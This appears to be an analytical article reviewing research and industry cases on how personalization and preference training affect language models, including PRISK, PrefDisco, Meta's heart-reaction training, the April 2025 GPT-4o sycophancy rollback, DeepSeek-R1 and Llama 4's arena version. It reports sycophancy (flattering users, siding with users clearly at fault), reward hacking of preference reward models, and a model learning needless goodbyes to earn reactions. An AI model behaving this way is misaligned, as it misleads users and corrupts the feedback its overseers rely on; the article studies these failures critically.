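On TruthfulQA, requests for clarity or brevity hurt accuracy the least, and requests for context or examples hurt it more. When asked whether evil spirits can possess people, one model correctly chose the option that possession isn't real. When the prompt added that the user likes background information, the model described beliefs from various cultures and then chose the option that people can be possessed. Brevity was still harmful in the Mistral algebra example. On MMLU, no kind of preference was consistently worse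 than the others.

The proposed remedy, Pref-Aligner, uses the model twice. The model first answers without seeing the preference, then edits that answer to suit the user. The table shows the breakage rate and how often the model failed to follow the preference, both as percentages.

| Model | Lost: direct | Lost: two steps | Preference not followed: direct | Preference not followed: two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
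| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.8 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.4 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 26.1 |
| Janus 7B | 21.9 | 5.2 | 19.5 | 87.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3 | 30.9 | 12.4 | 4.2 |

Llama and Gemma kept more correct answers with little loss of fit. Janus also kept more, but mostly by leaving its first answer unchanged, and Mistral introduced new errors while editing. The method therefore needs a model that can revise an answer reliably. On MATH problems with written solutions, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's breakage rate from 23.8% to 9.4% and its failures to follow the preference from 46.6% to 7.6%.

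GPT-4o mini judged whether replies followed the preference, and it agreed closely with four of the researchers on a sample of 200.

### Asking users what they want

A new user may not have stated any preferences. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested whether 21 models could discover a user's preferences by asking. They took 100 problems from each of ten benchmarks and matched each problem with ten invented users, whose preferences differed from problem to problem. Each model answered the problems under three conditions: with no information about the user, after a conversation of up to five turns, and with the full list of preferences.

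Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on every preference that mattered to the user, and a weighted average gave the overall fit, $S$. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the conversation had achieved:

$$100\times\frac{S_{\text{asked}}-S_{\text{no information}}}{S_{\text{full list}}-S_{\text{no information}}}.$$

If the fit is 3.0 with no information, 4.0 with the full list and 2.9 after asking, the score is −10. Scores were negative for 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark, which the paper reports as 29.0% of personalisation attempts doing worse than a generic answer. Each of these "attempts" is an average over many users rather than a single conversation, and the scores measure preference fit, not correctness. Sixteen of the 61 negative scores were within five points of zero, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

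Models asked an average of only about 1.5 questions, and those that asked more tended to fit users' preferences better. A model that asks one question and then rewrites its whole answer based on the reply can easily spoil something the user already liked.

Accuracy fell from 65.2% with no information about the user's preferences to 61.8% with the full list and 60.1% when the models asked about them. Two thirds of the loss thus occurred without any conversation. Accuracy fell most in mathematics, with a 12.1% loss on AIME, a set of competition problems, while it rose by 5.4% on CommonsenseQA. Preference fit followed a different pattern, as asking made it worse for 10 of the 21 models on MATH but for only five on AIME, about as many as on a test of social reasoning.

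Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics has limited models to a narrow set of solution methods, which fail when a user needs another approach. They didn't test this explanation. Some preferences may simply make a problem harder, as when a novice needs a solution without calculus.

The invented preferences are also uncertain because language models determined which ones mattered for each problem. The paper reports 61.5% accuracy against the majority vote of three annotators in a check of 20 scenarios, compared with about 50% for guessing.

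### What PRISK's three percentages measure

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with a framework called PRISK. They gave each model a user profile, excerpts from past conversations, both or neither. The profiles covered ten attributes, such as age, job and emotional state, and came partly from Reddit posts and partly from a language model. The conversations were all synthetic.

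The paper reports an average degradation of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7% on its three risks. These figures are percentage-point drops from the first column below to the last. Both columns average the published scores of all 13 models, and higher scores are better.

| Measure | No user information | Profile | Past conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
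| Share of useful options mentioned | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

The first drop is weak evidence about capability, because a model with no profile can hardly mention one, so a baseline near 100 is almost guaranteed. In a typical failure, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained the difference between two measures of national income to a retired police officer, then compared one of them to crime statistics. On GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell by at most 4.3% with a profile.

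For the second measure, the researchers pooled the advice that a model gave to many users and had a language model mark which options would be useful to each user. When given both kinds of personal information, a model mentioned on average 40% of the options marked as useful to the user. The model may have omitted options that the user would have wanted to consider, or options that it sensibly judged less suitable.

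The sycophancy results are harder to excuse. The score measures how far an answer moved towards the user's views compared with a general answer. When the researchers reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of responses in one test also switched sides. Even without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided 67.5% of the time with users who were clearly at fault, and adding a profile raised the rate by 19.5%.

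Asking a model to consider first whether it needed the personal information largely stopped it from making irrelevant remarks. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on that measure rose from 15.6 to 91.0. But its share of useful options rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%, compared with 83.0% without any information about the user.

Six annotators checked 102 of the automated judgements and agreed with 84% to 90% of them across the three measures. For two of the measures, they reviewed the judge's score and explanation, which makes agreement more likely than if they had scored the answers themselves.

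### Advice, moral judgement and debate

Profiles don't always make models more compliant. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) compared nine models' replies with and without a randomly generated profile. GPT-4o mini judged which reply in each pair showed more of a given quality, so a result of 50% means the profile made no difference.

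| Quality | Task | Personalised reply chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's emotions | Personal advice | 65.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | Personal advice | 26.8 |
| Validates the user's emotions | Moral judgement | 63.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | Moral judgement | 50.9 |
| Is open to the user's position | Debate | 70.4 |

Kelley and Riedl conclude that the effect depends on the model's role, with a profile making the model more independent when it gives advice and less independent when it debates. Their result for moral judgement doesn't fit this conclusion well, because they class moral judgement as advice but found no change in independence. The way they prepared the questions may also partly explain the advice result. They had removed the users' backstories, so a model without a profile had almost no information it could use to challenge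 a user's description of a problem.

In a test with one model, adding neutral text to the prompt had no effect, while basic demographic details alone made replies more open to the other side in 74% to 84% of pairs. Prompt length alone therefore does not explain the debate effect. But the models were defending positions the researchers had assigned, so becoming more open was not necessarily a mistake.

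In ten-round debates, a profile by itself did not significantly increase how often a model abandoned its position. The rate rose when the opponent, another copy of the same model, used invented personal experiences in its arguments. This changed both the arguments and the personal information, so the two effects are hard to separate. On factual questions from MMLU-Pro, profiles didn't systematically increase the errors models made when users challenged them.

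### Tracing sycophancy back to preference data

A model may have learned how to respond to a profile during preference training. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy in human preference data, reinforcement learning and prompts. They counted agreement as a failure only when the model should have corrected or doubted the user's claim.

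In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The researchers conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena is a serious exception, with a gap of 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 for invalid claims about morality or relationships. The researchers didn't train a model on any of these datasets, so the gaps don't show how much sycophancy such training would produce.

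Their training experiment used an automated judge instead. A language model wrote scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, some of which rewarded agreement. The instruction for supportiveness favoured answers that "validate their views". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO twice, once under a judge that emphasised the value and once under a judge that favoured its opposite.

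After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time when the judge emphasised the value, 36.93% when it favoured the opposite, and 37.89% when it was neutral. The gap between the first two rates grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 at step 1,000, and it had the same direction for all 20 values. However, the researchers had selected these values from 3,602 because they were likely to reward agreement. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can amplify a flaw in the judge's instructions, but not how common such flaws are.

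In tests on 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, from about 22% to 29%. It rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Another person's profile had no clear effect. The much larger drop of 61.7 points in PRISK is on a different measure, which scores how far an answer moves towards the user instead of counting answers that wrongly agree.

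In the dose-response test, the model first read a conversation of about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) that mixed the user's past messages with unrelated science and programming questions. Inappropriate agreement was 3.8 points higher when a tenth of the text was personal than when none was, 4.0 points higher when half was, and 3.2 points higher when all of it was. Increasing the personal share beyond a tenth therefore made little further difference. The test included no amount between zero and a tenth, which is about 3,200 tokens, so it's unclear from this test whether a single personal remark is enough or the effect builds up over the first few thousand tokens.

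Bhattacharjee and colleagues list other limits. Their users were synthetic and expressed preferences more clearly than real people do, so the effects are probably overstated. All the text was in English, and the conversations were written in advance, so users couldn't react to the model. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, so they couldn't test whether a model that thinks before answering would resist better. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers and was one of the models tested, although a check found no sign that it favoured its own answers. In validation samples, the grading method matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

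### When a less complete answer is a choice

Someone who asks for a short answer may not mind losing some detail. If a user wants three suggestions and gets the three that suit them best, PRISK can still record a loss because the model left out other useful options. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may want behaviour the paper counts as risky. Their annotators' ratings of usefulness also did not fall in proportion to the measured changes.

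This objection is much weaker when the answer is wrong. A user who asks for concision and receives 62 when the correct answer is 68 gets a wrong answer that is no shorter than the right one. Okite and colleagues selected preferences that should leave the correct option unchanged. On TruthfulQA, requests for more context did more harm than requests for brevity, and users who asked for more context can't have accepted errors in exchange for a shorter reply.

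Some users fall between these cases and would knowingly accept a somewhat higher risk of error for an answer they can read quickly or understand. These studies can't measure how many such users exist, because their users were invented or, for the Reddit profiles, took no part in the test. Finding out would require showing real users both kinds of answer and telling them how often each is wrong before they choose.

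## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies that run chatbots can give real users different versions of a model and record their preferences, which the prompt studies couldn't do. Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek have each described problems that arose when they used preference signals to train models for release. These cases show that the problems occur in large products, but they are weaker evidence about causes because a company preparing a release usually changes several things at once.

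### Meta's training on "love" reactions

The nearest thing to a controlled test comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies from the Meta AI chatbot to predict which ones users would react to with a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the training data.

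They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and love. Every version weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, so only the weight on love differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
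| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is a rise from 1,000 to about 1,280 hearts per million replies. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for this gain and 1% to 19% for the smaller gain of 9.7%. Both intervals are probably too narrow because they were calculated by assuming that prompts are independent, although one person may send many. The 9.7% gain could therefore be due to chance.

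Han and colleagues say that the training raised hearts by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the version with the 28% gain also scored 16% lower on helpfulness. It is unclear how serious that fall is, because rewards have no natural zero. A drop from 5.0 to 4.2 is 16%, but if 10 were added to every score, the same drop would be about 5%. The fall is also measured against a version trained only for helpfulness and safety, so the love-trained versions may still have been more helpful than the model they started from. The researchers attribute the loss to a fixed training budget, in which more effort on love leaves less for the other aims. They found that love and helpfulness generally went together, while love and safety conflicted.

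Training for hearts conflicted with safety partly because users rarely give one to a chatbot that refuses a request, so the reward model gave even appropriate refusals lower scores. Filtering the training data hardly helped. The researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate, but safety scores still fell by similar amounts in both versions trained to earn hearts.

The model also learned to end conversations. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. Both versions trained on heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, usually when a user's message was unclear.

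Most of the increase in hearts probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues observed, since goodbyes alone can't explain it. If replies with "bye" still earned hearts at twice the average rate, the extra goodbyes would have raised the overall rate by only about 2%. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Reply length barely changed.

The preferences in this case come from people who react with a heart, mostly in emotional conversations. Someone who asks for a tax rate and gets the right answer seldom sends one. Han and colleagues chose the signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This correlation between users doesn't show that training a model to earn hearts brings people back. The researchers suggest that counting the reward for hearts only when the helpfulness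 score is high might prevent needless goodbyes, but they left this for later work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to all its users. The updated model had been trained partly on a similar signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

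OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and added more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. The company believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It published no test that separates the effects of the changes.

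The formula for the ideal policy shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose that the reference model gives a flattering and an honest reply equally often, that the flattering reply's total reward is 0.2 lower, and that $\beta = 0.02$. The trained policy then almost never flatters. A change that adds 0.15 to the flattering reply's reward raises its probability to only about 8%. Two such changes put its reward 0.1 above the honest reply's and raise its probability to more than 99%, a problem that testing each change separately would not reveal.

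Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good. A small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which the launch process did not test for. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

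The live comparison was a poor check on this update because such comparisons measure, among other things, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the model had just been trained on. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not whether the ratings reflected what users needed. The simulated-judge experiments avoid this problem by keeping the gold score out of training. Meta's live test had the same weakness, since it counted the hearts that the model had been trained to increase, but Han and colleagues also read the replies and tracked other scores.

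OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy one flattering reply but lose trust in the model after many of them.

The ratings were pooled across everyone who gave them, so this was a failure to serve users in general. Neither statement suggests that the model lost general capability. It became less likely to disagree with people, though the company gave no figures for that.

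OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promising to block a launch over problems with deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

In its first statement, OpenAI also proposed letting people choose among several personalities, because a single default could not suit ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. That would help users who disagree about tone, but it wouldn't correct the tendency, common to many users, to reward agreement. It could even increase sycophancy, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that describing the user in the prompt did so. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

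### DeepSeek-R1's short preference stage

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, limited preference training to protect its model's reasoning. Its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a final 1,700-step stage of reinforcement learning. Programs that check answers supplied rewards for mathematics, code and logic. DeepSeek added rewards from preference models only in the last 400 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. A graph in the report shows the reward rising during training while performance falls on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site.

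The preferences used to train the helpfulness reward model came from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, rather than from users. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with their order varied at random. The developers kept 66,000 pairs for which its average judgment clearly favored one answer, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths. None of the questions needed special reasoning, and the reward model scored only the final answer, not the reasoning that led to it.

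DeepSeek treats the falling Codeforces score as a sign that the policy exploited errors in the reward model. The graph doesn't establish this, because it compares the learned reward with coding ability, not with human preferences. Answers to ordinary questions might have improved while the same parameter changes damaged coding. To tell these explanations apart, people would have to compare answers from early and late in the run.

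The report also gives benchmark scores for each stage of training, which is more useful than a single score for the finished model. The table shows some of them. A language model judged the first two tests, the Codeforces figures are competition ratings, and the other figures are percentages. The table includes both the English and Chinese versions of SimpleQA.

| Test | First supervised stage | First reinforcement learning | Second supervised stage | Final reinforcement learning |
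|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Codeforces | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MMLU | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA, English | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| SimpleQA, Chinese | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

The second supervised stage restarted from the pretrained model, using data that the previous version had helped generate. The same model can therefore be compared before and after training only in the two reinforcement-learning stages.

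In the final stage, scores rose on 17 of the 20 benchmarks in the full table. The exceptions were two versions of MMLU, which fell by 0.2 points each, and the Chinese factual questions, which fell by 3.2. AlpacaEval rose by more than 25 points and Arena-Hard by almost 17. Preference training can evidently be part of a stage that improves both fit and capability. But the stage also included mathematics and coding problems with checked answers, and the table has no scores from step 1,300, just before the preference rewards began. Coding could therefore have improved until then and declined afterwards without the table showing it.

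The Arena-Hard gain calls for some caution because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using the benchmark's own judging instructions. Human votes are somewhat reassuring, since R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena a week after its release in the ranking that adjusts for answer length and formatting.

A smaller experiment in the *DeepSeek-R1* report isolates one preference, for reasoning in a single language. During training, the model tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. It then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted this slight trade-off between capability and preference because people find such reasoning easier to read, but it assumed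 the preference instead of measuring it.

### Llama 4's two versions on LMArena

Meta also kept some of Llama 4's post-training light. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) says that supervised fine-tuning and DPO can restrict what a model tries during later reinforcement learning, and so lower its accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. For the Maverick model, Meta discarded more than half of the supervised data as too easy and saved a light round of DPO for the end. Such a loss of accuracy would differ from forgetting, because the early training would prevent the model from learning something new. The announcement gives no scores for each training stage to support the claim.

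The same announcement advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, the platform behind Chatbot Arena, for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. This was not the version developers could download. The table gives the ranks reported in The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

| Version of Maverick | Rank on LMArena |
|---|---|
| Experimental | 2 |
| Experimental, adjusted for length and formatting | 5 |
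| Released | 32 |

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which that version's answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have known the details first-hand.

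Ranks exaggerate differences where many models have similar scores, so a gap of 30 places may be smaller than it sounds. In a test reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an investigation of the platform, two versions of one model from the developer Cohere scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. On the leaderboard's scale, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of direct comparisons.

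The released version's rank also does not show that it was weak at other tasks. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on an index of seven benchmarks, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind the latest DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th on the research group's own index, out of the 101 models tracked at its release. Answer format also affected the Artificial Analysis scores. When the firm began to accept replies such as "The best answer is A", Maverick gained one point and the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, gained seven.

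The case therefore shows that tuning for voters can raise a model's rank, but it gives almost no evidence about whether such tuning lowers capability. Testing that would require running both versions on the same benchmarks, and for the experimental version Meta's announcement gives only the arena score. It also doesn't explain how the two versions were trained differently.

Some of the advantage may have come from choosing among versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private Meta models on the platform in the run-up to the launch. If all 27 had been equally good and each score had a margin of error of 20 points either way, the top scorer would have appeared about 20 points better than it was. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that this bias soon disappears as new votes come in. New votes do correct for luck, but if voters really like some versions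 more than others, the winner keeps its lead. The developer has then in effect run best-of-N sampling on whole models, using public votes to choose among them.

The study also tested the effect of tuning for the arena by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times for the same number of steps, varying only the share of data from arena comparisons.

| Share of arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard (%) | MMLU (%) |
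|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate against a version of Llama 3.1 8B more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell by 2.1 points with some arena data and by only 0.6 with more. The largest share of arena data did not cause the largest loss, as would be expected if arena data steadily eroded knowledge. The arena data also replaced examples of mathematics, code and instruction following, which could explain a small loss without any conflict between preferences and knowledge. The models were trained by imitation rather than RLHF, but the experiment shows that a preference-based score can rise substantially with little loss of general knowledge.
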